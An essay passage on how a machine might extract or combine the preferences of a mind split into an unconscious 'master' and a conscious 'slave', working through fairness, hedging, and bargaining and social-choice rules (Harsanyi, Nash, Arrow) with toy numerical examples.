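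Hanson also saw a serious drawback in narrowing the gap between the slave's values and the master's. This hypocrisy often helps persuade other people to associate with the agent. A slave that wanted power as much as the master does would never need surgery, but it would also tell the voters what it wanted. Suppose a sincere philanthropist has a 70 per cent chance of winning office and will otherwise end up in obscurity, and his campaign is worth 7 to the master. If open ambition cut the chance to 40 per cent, the campaign would be worth only 4, so the master would do better to leave the slave deceived.

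Two of Hanson's blog posts, reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's *Our Motives*, explain why he took this drawback seriously. In *Homo Hypocritus* (2010), he suggests that humans have such large brains mainly because people gained by bending social rules. Since most groups also punish deliberate evasion, it helps to bend the rules unconsciously while sincerely believing you keep them.

The other post, *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* (2006), discusses what to do when you notice that you are a hypocrite too. You can start living up to your ideals or admit that you care about them less than you thought. Hanson thinks most people try to live up to them and mostly end up deceiving themselves more. He compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which can warn the boss that something will look bad but has limited influence over policy. He guesses that if such a department had to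 be more honest, it would usually find it easier to admit to low motives than to get the company to adopt high ones. The post fits his reply to Dai, in which the slave also does most of the adjusting, though it doesn't argue for a compromise between the parts.

### Four grounds for giving the master something

Hanson's comments contain two reasons for a compromise: the parts depend on each other, and both lose by fighting. Alexander also took his critics to be asking for a settlement fair to the unconscious. Someone who doesn't know which part matters might also want a compromise as a hedge.

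Some of these reasons for a compromise depend on the master's moral status. Fairness applies only if the master is a moral subject, meaning something that we can wrong. Hedging needs only a reasonable chance that it is one. Dependence and gains from trade would be reasons even if the master, like a car engine, could not be wronged.

The slave needs the master because the master supplies all its interests apart from pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and the master needs the slave in order to do anything. Each therefore has a good reason to keep the other working, but this doesn't justify giving both a share when we extract the person's preferences. A man needs his liver too, and may drink less for its sake, but nobody would give the liver a share. All four of the mathematician's futures keep both parts working, so dependence gives us no reason to choose one future over another.

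Fairness is a reason to compromise. When the slave loves mathematics, the professorship is the second choice of both parts. Each of the other futures leaves at least one part at or near the bottom of its scale. If we can wrong the master, it seems unfair to give it nothing when the slave could still have a future that the slave scores at 7.

However, fair shares depend on how many parties there are. Hanson remarked that there are many ways to divide a mind into halves, which are useful if not taken too literally. If the mind consists of many specialized systems, as Kurzban argues, there may be no correct number of parties. If Dai's master were described as four systems, one each for health, sex, status and power, a rule that gave every part an equal share would cut the slave's share from a half to a fifth, though nothing in the man had changed.

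A fair judge might also consider how the parties have treated each other. The master has spent decades rewriting the slave's values for its own purposes and without asking. If one person did this to another, few of us would think the offender deserved half of the victim's future. A defender of the master could reply that the slave would have had almost no interests without the surgery, so there was nobody with other plans to ask. That is plausible for the earliest surgery, but not for the one that ends the slave's love of mathematics.

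Hedging avoids the question of what the parts deserve. Suppose that only one of them counts, that the probability of its being the master is *m*, and that a point is worth the same whichever part it is. While the slave loves mathematics, the futures are worth:

- high office: 10*m*
- obscure mathematics: 10(1 − *m*)
- respected professorship: 6*m* + 7(1 − *m*) = 7 − *m*
- anonymous giving: *m* + 2(1 − *m*) = 2 − *m*

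The professorship is best if *m* is between one third and seven-elevenths, or about 64 per cent. Anyone as confident as Alexander that unconscious wants don't matter should still choose obscure mathematics. After the turn to philanthropy, the professorship is never best. Anonymous giving is best if *m* is below four-thirteenths, or about 31 per cent, and high office is best above that. A cautious person who thought there was a one-in-three chance that the master is the part that counts would then choose high office, which gives the master everything it wants.

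Some philosophers doubt that people should hedge against moral error. Brian Weatherson argues in *Running Risks Morally* (2014) that uncertainty about the facts should make us careful, but that uncertainty about morality doesn't give us the same reason for care. We are uncertain about the master in both ways. If we don't know whether it can feel, almost everyone would agree that we should consider the risk of hurting it. If we are sure that it feels nothing and wonder only whether unfelt desires matter, his argument would undermine the case for hedging.

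### When both parts gain

Gains from trade are the most appealing of the four reasons to compromise, because neither part of the mind has to care about the other. In a comment on a 2009 Econlib post about Hanson, a reader discussed the maxim that every side can expect more from compromise deals than from all-out conflict. He thought this was true in many situations but not all, citing divorce lawyers. He added that these lawyers also see people treat even obvious chances for mutual gain as if one side had to lose.

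The toy agent shows when the maxim holds. Suppose the mathematician has no fortune to give away. If the parts fight, the master will try to turn him to philanthropy so that he runs for office, and we can assume he would win. The surgery comes in time with probability *s*. Otherwise he settles permanently into obscure mathematics. Fighting is therefore worth 10*s* to the master and, on the mathematician's present scores, 10(1 − *s*) to the mathematician. If they instead agree that he will take the professorship and keep his love of mathematics, the outcome is worth 6 to the master and 7 to the mathematician.

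Both of them gain from this deal if *s* is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the surgery is less reliable than that, the mathematician would prefer no deal, and if it is more reliable, the master would. So the delays and imprecision that Hanson mentioned make conflict unpleasant and also give the master a reason to compromise, since a master that always operated perfectly and on time would gain nothing from a deal.

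Michael Vassar, commenting on Alexander's 2010 post, said he thought of his own mind somewhat like this. He described the part of it that handles symbols as a forum where different agents negotiate trades that benefit them all, and said he enjoyed the gains. But negotiating requires parties that can make offers and keep their word. The slave in Dai's agent doesn't normally know the master exists, and the master can't speak. Even if they reached an agreement, the master could wait until the mathematician had become a professor, notice an opening in politics, and operate anyway.

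### The beggar across the street

The conscious part might get something from the unconscious without any agreement. In Alexander's 2010 model, where the unconscious controls actions and the conscious part only talks, the conscious part's sincerity is valuable to the unconscious because it wins friends and allies. That sincerity would soon disappear if the conscious part noticed that its words never led to action. For example, a man who kept swearing eternal love and leaving the next morning would eventually start to sound doubtful.

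The unconscious therefore supports good deeds, to convince both other people and the conscious mind. In one of Alexander's examples, a man is in love with a woman who would admire him for caring about rainforests. Whether he donates depends on how much he wants her, how impressed she would be, how far the donation would convince her that he cares, and how much it costs. But if he gave only when she was with him, he would notice. So he also gives a little to a stranger collecting for the rainforests when she isn't there.

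Alexander used this model to explain why he had crossed the street a few weeks earlier to avoid a beggar. Crossing seemed irrational, because either he wanted beggars to have his money or he didn't, but it made sense for the unconscious. If the beggar asked, the unconscious would have to give him money or let the conscious mind see itself refuse. Crossing the street preserved both the money and Alexander's belief that he was compassionate.

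Some invented numbers show why noticing this makes a difference. Suppose that, for the man's unconscious, giving the beggar a coin is a loss of 1, and refusing is a loss of 5 because it damages his belief in his own compassion. Crossing the street is a loss of almost nothing, so he crosses. Once he realizes that crossing is a way of refusing, it also becomes a loss of 5, and giving the coin becomes the smallest loss.

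This gives the conscious part some leverage even though it doesn't control the man's actions. By recognizing the unconscious's evasions, it can get the unconscious to give. But that leverage is limited by how much the conscious part's good opinion of itself is worth to the unconscious. If the beggar needed a gift that cost the unconscious 20, the unconscious would let that opinion suffer or find an excuse. The unconscious can also protect itself by making the conscious part worse at reasoning. If a man understood that his concern for the rainforest was a reason to cycle to work, his unconscious would have to cycle or lose some of his sincerity. It avoids both if he never makes the connection, and Alexander thinks this may be why people are so good at rationalizing.

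Alexander's readers suggested explanations for crossing the street to avoid the beggar that don't require two parts with different aims. People avoid awkward encounters, just as they don't answer the phone when they know it's a telemarketer. Or someone might sensibly avoid giving to beggars because a small good deed would leave him less willing to give to a better cause. Alexander's evidence that noticing works was also only his prediction that he probably wouldn't cross the street again.

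Another reader objected that evolving better ways to hide lies would be easier than evolving a conscious mind that believes them. A reply to a similar objection was that people expect others to have a conscious part with some influence over what they do. Someone without one would seem less trustworthy than everyone else, even if the rest of his mind were unusually honest. This would explain why partial hypocrisy is advantageous, but it assumes that most people already have such minds, so it doesn't explain how the first ones evolved.

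If the model is right, the conscious part gets roughly what its sincerity is worth to the unconscious, and the resulting balance isn't a fair settlement. A spokesman with an honest face might be paid more than his colleagues for a similar reason. The slave in Dai's agent has a stronger position because it also chooses the actions, so the master needs its work as well as its sincerity. But the master can change what the slave would insist on.

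### Bargaining with a wildfire

In 2011, Alexander argued against negotiating with the unconscious because negotiation works only with intelligent beings. He compared it to offering tornadoes some empty villages to destroy if they stayed away from inhabited ones. Both sides would supposedly benefit, but a tornado can't keep an agreement and doesn't want to destroy villages. He thought the unconscious likewise has tendencies rather than preferences, so it will go on seeking reward and avoiding punishment whatever deal you think you have made.

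He didn't recommend suppressing every unconscious urge. Foresters who put out every small fire let fuel build up, which makes the next large fire worse, so they now allow controlled burns. A dieter could similarly allow himself cake on Saturdays to avoid a binge later, without believing that his unconscious urges deserve fair treatment.

This objection mainly weakens the argument from trade, because a deal needs someone to keep it. It also weakens the argument from fairness if having no preferences means having no interests. It doesn't affect the argument from dependence, because people can depend on something that has no preferences, such as a forest.

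The comparison with tornadoes seems too strong, though, because Alexander says that the unconscious responds to reward and punishment, which a tornado doesn't. A dog can't sign a contract either, but its owner can teach it that waiting quietly brings food, and the arrangement lasts because the dog benefits each time. The beggar example describes a similar arrangement, in which the unconscious pays whenever being caught would be worse. In the 2010 model, the unconscious can even carry out complicated plots to deceive the conscious mind, so it could presumably take part in a bargain, although it might well cheat.

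Alexander's caution is still useful with real people, because not every lapse is a demand from another part of the mind. One of his readers, Nancy Lebovitz, reported that eating too much refined carbohydrate could leave her doing very little for a day or two while thinking "I don't care". This looked to her like a psychological problem, but it seemed to follow what she ate, though she hadn't kept records. If diet was the cause, treating the lapse as a protest by her unconscious and offering concessions would not have addressed it.

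A dieter who allows himself cake on Saturdays might be doing it only to manage his appetite, or as a fair compromise with a part of himself that he thinks has a claim to the cake. The two can look the same from outside until someone invents a way to remove the appetite permanently. If he was only managing his appetite, he should remove it as soon as he safely can, but if he was honoring a claim, removing the appetite would be a way of breaking his word.

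### Which side an outsider should help

Alexander wrote as an ally of his own conscious mind, but a doctor, a friend or a machine has to decide which side to help. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), the economist Thomas Schelling described women who ask their obstetricians to withhold anaesthetic during delivery. Some don't want a mask of gas within reach, because they know they would use it. If such a patient begs for the gas during labour, the doctor must decide which request to follow.

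The usual arguments for the slave don't settle which of the woman's preferences to follow. She is conscious and speaks for herself both before and during labour, and during labour she knows more about the pain. Nor is it always right to follow the preference of whoever planned ahead. In another of Schelling's examples, from an early film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab's crew hold him down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab pleads with them to stop, and most people think they should carry on. But if a woman with anorexia asked a friend to keep food away from her, most people would hope that the friend gave her dinner when she weakened.

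Schelling thought there was little room for compromise between such selves, because they aren't in charge at the same time and the person has no internal mediator. An outsider can sometimes fill that role. The doctor could agree beforehand to give the woman the gas only if she kept asking for fifteen minutes. This would protect her plan from a brief panic without committing her to hours of pain she had underestimated.

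A machine could mediate between the master and the slave in a similar way. It could give the mathematician his professorship and block any surgery that would end his love of mathematics. The bargain wouldn't depend on the master keeping its word, which removes much of Alexander's objection. But a machine powerful enough to enforce the bargain could also exclude the master altogether, so we need a reason for it to offer the master anything.

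### A slave that no longer needs a bargain

Dai raised a similar case with Hanson. Dai accepted that the master and the slave would want to get along day to day, as far as the need for hypocrisy allowed, but asked what the slave would owe the master if the slave could start its own AI before the master reacted.

Hanson objected that neither part can function without the other, so a takeover would seem to require completely redesigning the human mind. Someone pointed out that the discussion explicitly involved all-powerful AIs. Hanson answered that there were so many possible redesigns that he hardly knew where to begin. Someone then asked him for the simplest extrapolation from his usual way of thinking, with as many disclaimers as he liked. Another reader thought we could at least learn something about this way of dividing up the mind from a clear answer for the toy model.

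His doubts about redesigning the mind are reasonable, but Dai's case doesn't require a redesign. The slave only has to start an AI that ignores the master's wishes. Both parts can stay in the man's head and go on depending on each other while the AI acts on the values the slave had when he started it. The AI could also maintain the master, keeping appetite, pleasure and pain in working order, without giving it any status or power. The master would survive because the slave depends on it, but it could still get nothing it wants.

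The gains from trade disappear too. Suppose the mathematician's AI guarantees him a lifetime of theorems and blocks all further surgery. The master then has nothing left to offer him. In the earlier calculation, *s* falls to zero, so he gets 10 without a deal and only 7 with one.

The master and the slave might have made a bargain before the machine was built, when neither knew which would win. The slave would agree to share if it won, and the master would agree not to interfere. The master could make the slave's promise reliable by giving it a terminal value of keeping the bargain. But a master that foresaw the machine would do better to give the slave a horror of building one, as it did with wire-heading. The bargain therefore makes sense only if the master can foresee the machine but can't prevent it, and in Dai's case the master doesn't foresee it.

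The slave's altruistic AI complicates Dai's own example. If it would save thousands of people from malaria, the slave has a strong reason to run it whatever he owes the master, because those people count as well. The mathematician's AI is a better test, since nobody but the master loses much when the mathematician spends his life on theorems that nobody reads.

Fairness and hedging are the only grounds left in the mathematician's case, and both depend on the chance that he can wrong the master. Hanson's replies don't address that possibility. If the mathematician is certain that the master feels nothing and that only feeling matters, none of the four grounds gives him a reason to choose the professorship.

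## Calculating a compromise

If someone thinks it may be possible to wrong the master, and so wants both parts to get something, a machine acting on this view needs a rule for how much each part gets. The simplest rule is to add the two parts' scores for each future and choose the future with the highest total. As long as the slave loves mathematics, the professorship wins with 13, against 10 for high office, 10 for obscure mathematics and 3 for anonymous giving.

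A sensible friend would probably have suggested this too, but the calculation assumes that one of the master's points is worth the same as one of the slave's. We could triple all the master's scores without changing which gambles the master accepts. Office would then total 30 and the professorship 25, so the machine would put the man in office.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He was writing about societies, but his theorem applies equally well to parts of a mind. It needs three assumptions:

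- Each part's preferences over gambles are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.
- The combined preferences are consistent in the same way.
- If every part is indifferent between two prospects, so are the combined preferences.

It follows that the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus a constant:

U(future) = *a* × (master's score) + *b* × (slave's score) + *c*

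If the combined preferences also favor one prospect over another whenever one part prefers it and the other part is indifferent, then *a* and *b* are both positive. These assumptions suit extraction because its purpose was to get consistent preferences that a machine could act on. But the theorem doesn't determine *a* and *b*, so it leaves open whether the man should be a professor or a politician.

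Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected to Harsanyi's second assumption in 1967. Suppose the professorship has gone to somebody else, and the machine must choose between office and obscure mathematics. Each option totals 10, and so does tossing a coin between them. A machine that adds scores therefore has no reason to toss the coin, although many people would think it fairer to give each part an even chance. That assumption rules out preferring the coin toss, because consistent preferences over gambles can't rank a gamble above all its possible outcomes.

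Harsanyi's defenders can reply that after the toss one part has 10 and the other has 0, as if the machine had simply chosen. Since the outcome is the same, the toss matters only if the losing part could still have a complaint about how the machine decided, and it is hard to imagine Dai's master caring about that.

### Finding a common scale

The table already uses one common method, which scores each part's worst future 0 and its best future 10. This prevents either part from getting more influence by having bigger numbers, but it makes the answer depend on which futures are on the list.

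For example, we could add a fifth future in which the man is publicly disgraced. The master would score it at −20 on its present scale, while the slave gives it a 5, because he could still prove theorems. If we stretch the master's scale to run from 0 for disgrace to 10 for office, obscure mathematics rises from 0 to 6.7 and the professorship from 6 to 8.7. The totals are now 16.7 for obscure mathematics and 15.7 for the professorship, so the compromise is no longer the professorship, even though nobody was proposing to disgrace the man.

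Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended another method, which rescales each set of scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. The master's and the slave's scores for the original four futures have nearly equal variances, so this method also selects the professorship. But its result also depends on which futures are listed, and adding several near-copies of one future can change it.

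Harsanyi thought we could compare people by imagining ourselves in their positions, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. You might try to imagine being the slave without his theorems, and then being the master without its status. But if the master isn't conscious, there is nothing it is like to be the master, so there is nothing to imagine in the second case.

Kenneth Arrow, a founder of the modern theory of collective choice, thought that comparing different people's utilities had no meaning. Two parts of one brain might be easier to compare, since the brain settles their disagreements every day. Kaj Sotala's essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a model in which different brain systems send bids for and against actions to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Strong bids inhibit weaker ones until one action wins. The brain also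 weights some concerns more than others, so a threat to survival usually outbids a wish to explore. Sotala thinks this amounts to an implicit calculation of expected utility. A machine could perhaps read those weights and use them as *a* and *b*.

A system's weight measures how much influence it has, which may differ from how much it deserves. In Sotala's own example, Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. He grew up agreeing to everything, so part of his mind began avoiding anyone who might ask him for something. When that failed, he eventually developed exhaustion and depression, which gave him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he had promised. The systems that protect Eric have very heavy weights because he was once in danger. A machine that copied those weights would keep him exhausted to protect him from the dangers of a childhood home he left years ago.

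### Nash's bargaining rule

The mathematician John Nash found a way to avoid the common scale in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). His rule starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no bargain. If the master would get *d*ₘ and the slave *d*ₛ, the rule selects the future, or the lottery between futures, that maximizes the product of their gains:

(master's score − *d*ₘ) × (slave's score − *d*ₛ)

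Suppose each part gets 0 if they fail to agree. Multiplying the two parts' scores gives 6 × 7 = 42 for the professorship, 1 × 2 = 2 for anonymous giving, and 0 for the other two futures. No lottery does better than 42. Tripling the master's scores triples every product, so the professorship still wins. Adding 100 to all the master's scores makes no difference either, because it also adds 100 to what the master gets if they fail to agree.

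Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The bargain must leave no way to make one party better off without harming the other, and it must treat the parties alike if their situations are alike. It must also stay the same if someone rescales a party's utilities or removes options that the parties wouldn't have agreed on anyway.

The compromise depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose the master can fall back on securing the man a minor government post, worth 7 to the master and 0 to the slave. The master won't accept a guaranteed professorship, which is worth only 6 to it, but it might accept a lottery with a probability *p* of high office and a professorship otherwise. The lottery is worth 6 + 4*p* to the master and 7 − 7*p* to the slave, so the rule maximizes (4*p* − 1) × (7 − 7*p*), which gives *p* = 5/8. If the slave has the fallback instead, such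 as a job as a night watchman with plenty of time to work on theorems, worth 8 to him and 0 to the master, the bargain shifts in his favor.

| If there is no bargain | The bargain | Worth to master | Worth to slave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master 0, slave 0 | Professorship | 6 | 7 |
| Master 7, slave 0 | 5/8 high office, 3/8 professorship | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| Master 0, slave 8 | 1/3 professorship, 2/3 obscure mathematics | 2 | 9 |

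The bargain also depends on how good the master is at surgery. In the earlier case, the man has no fortune and the surgery comes in time with probability *s*. With everything else fixed, the rule gives him the professorship for certain when *s* is 0.45, a 21 per cent chance of office when *s* is 0.6, and about an 80 per cent chance when *s* is 0.9.

### Should the stronger part get more?

The rule is right to consider power if we want to predict what two bargainers will agree on, because a part that can get 7 by itself won't settle for 6. But the machine isn't predicting a deal, and it doesn't need both parts to agree because it can enforce whatever it chooses.

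R. B. Braithwaite discussed a similar problem in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in adjoining rooms with thin walls, and they must divide up their evenings. Each would most like to play alone, but Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every night, and Braithwaite's solution, which differs slightly from Nash's, gives him more of the evenings. John Rawls objected that division according to threat advantage isn't a conception of justice.

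Rawls's objection seems even stronger for the toy agent. The master threatens to cause pain and take away what its victim loves, and it is odd to give the master a larger share of the man's life for being good at this. It is just as odd to give the slave a larger share if his advantage is that he happens to know how to program. When he can use his own AI to guarantee himself a lifetime of theorems, he gets 10 without a bargain, and the rule leaves the master with nothing.

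We could choose a fairer disagreement point, such as a coin toss between the two parts' favourites, which is worth 5 to each. Nash's rule then gives the man a 55 in 56 chance of the professorship and a 1 in 56 chance of high office. This seems reasonable, but the fairness comes from our choice of the coin toss, and someone who thought the master deserved less could have chosen a different disagreement point.

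### The same rules two weeks later

After the turn to philanthropy, both rules select high office, which gives the master everything it wants. The sums are 16 for high office, 11 for anonymous giving, 8 for the professorship and 0 for obscure mathematics. With a disagreement point of 0 for each part, high office also has the highest product, 10 × 6 = 60, and no lottery over the options has a higher one.

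The compromise is open to the same objection as the slave's preferences, because its result depends on the week in which it is calculated. The master's scores stay fixed, but the slave's change with each surgery. Averaging the slave's scores over his life before adding the master's would remove this dependence, but if he spends equal time on mathematics and philanthropy, office still wins by 13 to 10.5.

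Other bargaining rules give the master less. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. If each part starts from 0, the philanthropist would get a 9/13 chance of office and a 4/13 chance of giving his money away, worth about 7.2 both to him and to the master. Two weeks earlier, the mathematician would have got a 10/11 chance of the professorship and a 1/11 chance of office. This division is more even, but it still depends heavily on the date.

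### Rewriting the other side

The master can also take advantage of this. If it learns that a machine is coming to add up the scores, it can leave the slave alone and get the professorship, worth 6, or first make him a philanthropist and get office, worth 10. It might do even better to give him a passion for office itself, in case anyone changes the rules.

Economists who study voting and bargaining worry about people who lie about what they want. It is harder to deal with a master who rewrites the slave's values, because the slave will sincerely tell the machine that he wants to do good in office, and a perfect scan of his brain would confirm it. The slave can't retaliate, since he can't change the master's values.

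Parts of a real mind may influence each other in cruder ways. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a passage from *The Society of Mind* in which Minsky describes getting bored and sleepy while working on a problem. He imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and an angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working for a while. In fact, Challenger had never been interested in that sort of problem. On Minsky's account, the part of him that wanted to work had used anger to hold off sleep. A machine that extracted his preferences at that moment would have found a strong desire to beat Professor Challenger, which another part of him had stirred up with a false story.

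One remedy is to make sure that the master gains nothing from the surgery. In 2015, Armstrong similarly described an artificial agent that pursues one goal before a change of values and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The machine could announce that it will give the master the 6 points from the original bargain, whatever the slave wants by the time it arrives. If the slave has become a philanthropist, the best way to do this is a lottery with a 5/9 chance of office and a 4/9 chance of anonymous giving. The lottery is worth 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 1 = 6 to the master, the same as without the surgery, and about 7.8 to the philanthropist.

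This approach works only if the machine knows what the slave wanted before the master began preparing for the machine's arrival. The machine must therefore choose a cutoff date after which the master gains nothing by altering the slave's preferences. A master that can guess the date will alter them just before it.

### Counting the master twice

Even if nobody is trying to cheat, the philanthropist's total for office looks suspicious. Of the 16 points, 10 come from the master and 6 come from a slave whom the master made philanthropic so that he would run for office. The total therefore seems to count the master's preference twice.

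Ronald Dworkin raised a related complaint about utilitarian sums in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their votes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and again from those of his admirers. But Dworkin was concerned with preferences about what other people should get. The philanthropist has never heard of the master, so he doesn't want office for the master's sake. He wants to help the poor. An objection to counting his 6 points therefore has to be about their origin, which is also the origin of his earlier love of mathematics.

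If we discount everything the master installed, we should therefore discount the mathematician's scores as well as the philanthropist's. Halving the mathematician's scores gives office 10, the professorship 9.5 and obscure mathematics 5. The master would then win even before the surgery, because we penalized the slave for something the master did to him. If we ignore installed values entirely, only the master's scores remain. We could instead leave out the master's own scores, because they already influence the result through the slave, but then the machine is following the slave again.

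The double counting is easier to correct if the slave knows about the master and feels some sympathy for it. Suppose the mathematician values each of the master's points at 0.8 of his own. He would then choose the professorship, at 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.8, over obscure mathematics at 10 and office at 8. If the machine adds the master's scores to these sympathetic scores, office wins with 18 to the professorship's 17.8, because the master's preferences are counted once through the mathematician's sympathy and again directly. The machine should first ask him to score the options for himself alone, and only then add the master's scores.

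### More than two parts

Two parts of a mind can disagree, but three or more can also produce circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth May showed this in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

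The very intelligent partner beats the very good-looking one on intelligence and wealth, the very good-looking partner beats the rich one on intelligence and looks, and the rich partner beats the very intelligent one on looks and wealth. A student who always chose the partner with the advantage on two of the three criteria would therefore have circular preferences, and 17 of the 62 did. No student's preferences formed the opposite circle. Of the others, 21 gave the ranking by intelligence alone, 12 gave the ranking by looks alone, and none gave the ranking by wealth alone.

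We can think of each of the 17 students as having three sub-agents with one vote each. Suppose a machine tried to find the best partner for such a student by putting two candidates to a vote and then matching the winner against the third. The candidate left out of the first vote would always win, so the result would depend on which two candidates the machine compared first.

These cycles can arise even when each criterion is clear on its own. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) gives the example of an engineer who compares four designs by weight, cost and power-to-weight ratio. Each criterion ranks the designs in an intuitive way, yet for three of the designs, a majority of the criteria rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

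Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, but in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) Arrow proved that every other way has some comparable defect. His theorem applies whenever there are at least three options and two or more parties, though only finitely many. No rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
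- If every party prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined ranking of any two options depends only on how the parties rank those two.
- The combined ranking covers every pair of options and has no cycles.
- No party is a dictator, whose every strict preference becomes the combined preference whatever the others want.

Arrow was thinking of voters, but his theorem also applies when the parties share one body. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to a single person in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (1986). Faust complains that two souls live in his breast, and Bismarck said that he himself had "a whole squabbling crowd" (quoted by the economics blogger Vienneau, 2009). Steedman and Krause argue that a person who ranks the options differently from several points of view has the same difficulty forming an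 overall ranking as a society does.

For a mind with one master and one slave, the theorem implies that any rule satisfying Arrow's other conditions must make one part a dictator. That leaves only rules that follow the master and rules that follow the slave, which are the answers the compromise was supposed to replace.

Dai's master never changes its ranking, so a rule for this one agent needn't work for every combination of rankings. The slave could decide between high office and the professorship, and the master could decide every other comparison. This gives a consistent ranking whatever the slave wants, with the professorship first for the mathematician and office first for the philanthropist. But a procedure for people in general can't assume that everybody's unconscious ranks office first, and somebody would still have to choose which part decides which comparisons.

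We could also reject Arrow's condition about pairs. The Borda count, an old voting method, does this by giving each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose the mathematician's only possible futures are office, the professorship and obscure mathematics. If each part gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, all three tie with 2 points. If we add anonymous giving, which both parts rank just below the professorship, and award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the professorship wins with 4 points. Office and obscure mathematics get 3 each, and giving gets 2. Adding giving breaks the tie in the professorship's favour, even though neither part prefers giving to the professorship.

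Nash's rule escapes Arrow's theorem partly because its comparison of any two options also depends on a third, the disagreement point. The sum escapes because it uses how much each part wants something, while Arrow allows only the order of each part's preferences. Amartya Sen recommended using richer information of this kind. According to Gaertner, the philosopher Samir Okasha proposed the same solution for scientists who choose between theories by accuracy, simplicity and other criteria. Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, replied that for most of those criteria we can only rank the theories, with no common measure. A similar doubt applies to a mind with many parts, since the preferences of each additional part must also be placed on the common scale.

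### Working backwards from choices

So far, we have worked from the parts' known preferences to the combined choice, but with real people we usually know only the choices. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (2007), Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman treat a person's choices as a compromise among several preferences held at once, and seek every set of preferences that could have produced the observed choices. More than one set usually fits, so the method gives upper and lower limits for how much a change helps or harms the person instead of a single figure.

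One proposal counts a change as an improvement only if all the inner preferences agree that it is. The mathematician and the master agree about only one of the six pairs of futures, since both prefer the professorship to anonymous giving. If we include the philanthropist, all three agree on none of the pairs. Requiring unanimity avoids wronging any of the parts, but it gives the machine almost nothing to do.

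Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that even when a person's choices are perfectly consistent, Green and Hojman's approach generally gives a different answer from standard economics, which takes those choices as a complete guide to her welfare. A woman might choose the same job every time because one of her preferences always outvotes another, and the unanimity test would still give weight to the preference that lost.

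Bernheim and Rangel prefer to rely on the choices themselves. Roughly, they count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, and they accept that this leaves many comparisons unsettled. They see nothing in the choices alone that shows which to trust when someone chooses differently at different times. For the mathematician, this method settles only what he and the philanthropist already agreed on, that anonymous giving is better than high office. The master would disagree, but it never chooses anything, so its preference doesn't count.

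According to Green and Hojman's later paper, *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (2015), almost any reasonable rule for combining preferences can produce any pattern of choices, given a suitable mixture of preferences. "Reasonable" here mainly means that a chosen option stays chosen when some of the inner preferences rank it higher. So if we may invent as many inner parts as we like, no behaviour could show that we were wrong about them.

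If a mind has only two preferences, they can explain why people choosing among three options often pick the one between two extremes. This is how the professorship comes to look attractive. But two preferences can't explain cycles, so on this model May's 17 students must each have had at least three, and a division into master and slave would be too simple for them.

*Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences* (Baldiga and Green, 2010) measures the conflict between two preferences as the probability that they would lead to different choices from a randomly selected set of options. The four futures form eleven sets with at least two members. If each set is equally likely, the probability of disagreement is 10/11 between the master and the mathematician, and 6/11 between the master and the philanthropist. Baldiga and Green also propose rules for finding the choices with the most expected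 assent. Such a measure should be used cautiously as a guide to inner harmony, because the master reduced the conflict by using surgery to change the other side's preferences.

### When every part can gain

In all these calculations, somebody usually gives something up. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when every part of a composite agent can be better off inside it than alone, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They study neural networks, but the mathematics is general. They represent each part by the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes, and treat it as favouring the outcomes it makes likely. A part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

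Linear pooling combines the parts by averaging their probabilities. It provably can never make one part better off without making another worse off. It works like choosing a dictator by lot, and the lot may fall to a part that wants what the others hate. Logarithmic pooling instead raises each part's probabilities to a power equal to that part's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This favours outcomes that no part considers very unlikely. With three or more outcomes, it can make every part strictly better off.

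Suppose one part of the mind gives office a probability of 40 per cent, the professorship 59.99 per cent and obscure mathematics 0.01 per cent, while the other part reverses the figures for office and obscure mathematics. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives the professorship about 98 per cent, and each part's expected utility rises from −0.67 to −0.60. Linear pooling leaves each part with a 20 per cent chance of the outcome it can't stand, and its expected utility falls to −2.33.

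With only two outcomes, such as office and obscure mathematics, the two parts can't both gain, even under logarithmic pooling. The pooled probability of office must lie between the parts' own probabilities, so pooling raises it for the part that gave office the lower probability and lowers it for the other. The first part gains only if it already thought office the more likely outcome, and the second gains only if it thought office the less likely one. These conditions can't both hold, because the first part would then have given office the higher probability.

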